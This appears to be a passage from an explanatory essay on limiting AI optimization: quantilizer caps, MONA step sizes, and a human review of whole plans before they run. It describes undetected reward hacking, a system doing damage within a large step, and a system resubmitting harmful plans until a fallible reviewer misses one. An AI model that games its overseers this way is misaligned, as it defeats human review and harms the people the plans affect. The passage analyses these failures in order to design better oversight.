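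It is also hard to know where to set the cap. Farquhar and colleagues point out that distance from a human-like policy isn't directly connected to danger, and that nobody can tune it by watching for reward hacking they can't detect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as you turn it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows how to compute the best policy for a whole sequential task under a single limit on expected hidden cost, and the computation is not much harder than ordinary planning. But the method needs a finite model of the task, which is available for a grid with two boxes but not for a building project.

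Larger steps are a second remedy, and they look attractive in the middle column of the table. Six choices among blocks of ten steps come within about four points of the quantilizer, and take 600 step samples where the quantilizer would need about 60 million. But a larger step gives the system more room to do something undesirable within it, which MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making steps as large as the overseer can still evaluate accurately, but always too small for the system to do serious damage in a single step.

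The third remedy is to have someone review the whole plan before the system carries it out. Only this remedy could catch the five payments of £9,900. It works best when the reviewer did not help choose the steps, since an evaluator that overrated the plan while the system was building it will probably overrate it again at the end.

The system must also not use the reviewer's verdict as another score for selecting plans. Suppose a reviewer misses one harmful plan in a hundred. If the system submits one harmful plan and must stop if it is rejected, the plan gets through 1% of the time. If the system can keep submitting new harmful versions, up to a hundred, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, at least one gets through 63% of the time.

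Review takes time, and the plan has to exist before anyone acts on it. An overseer can review a proof or a route before it is used. But an agent that negotiates with suppliers has to respond to what they say, so its overseer must either approve a plan that will soon be out of date or go back to approving one step at a time.
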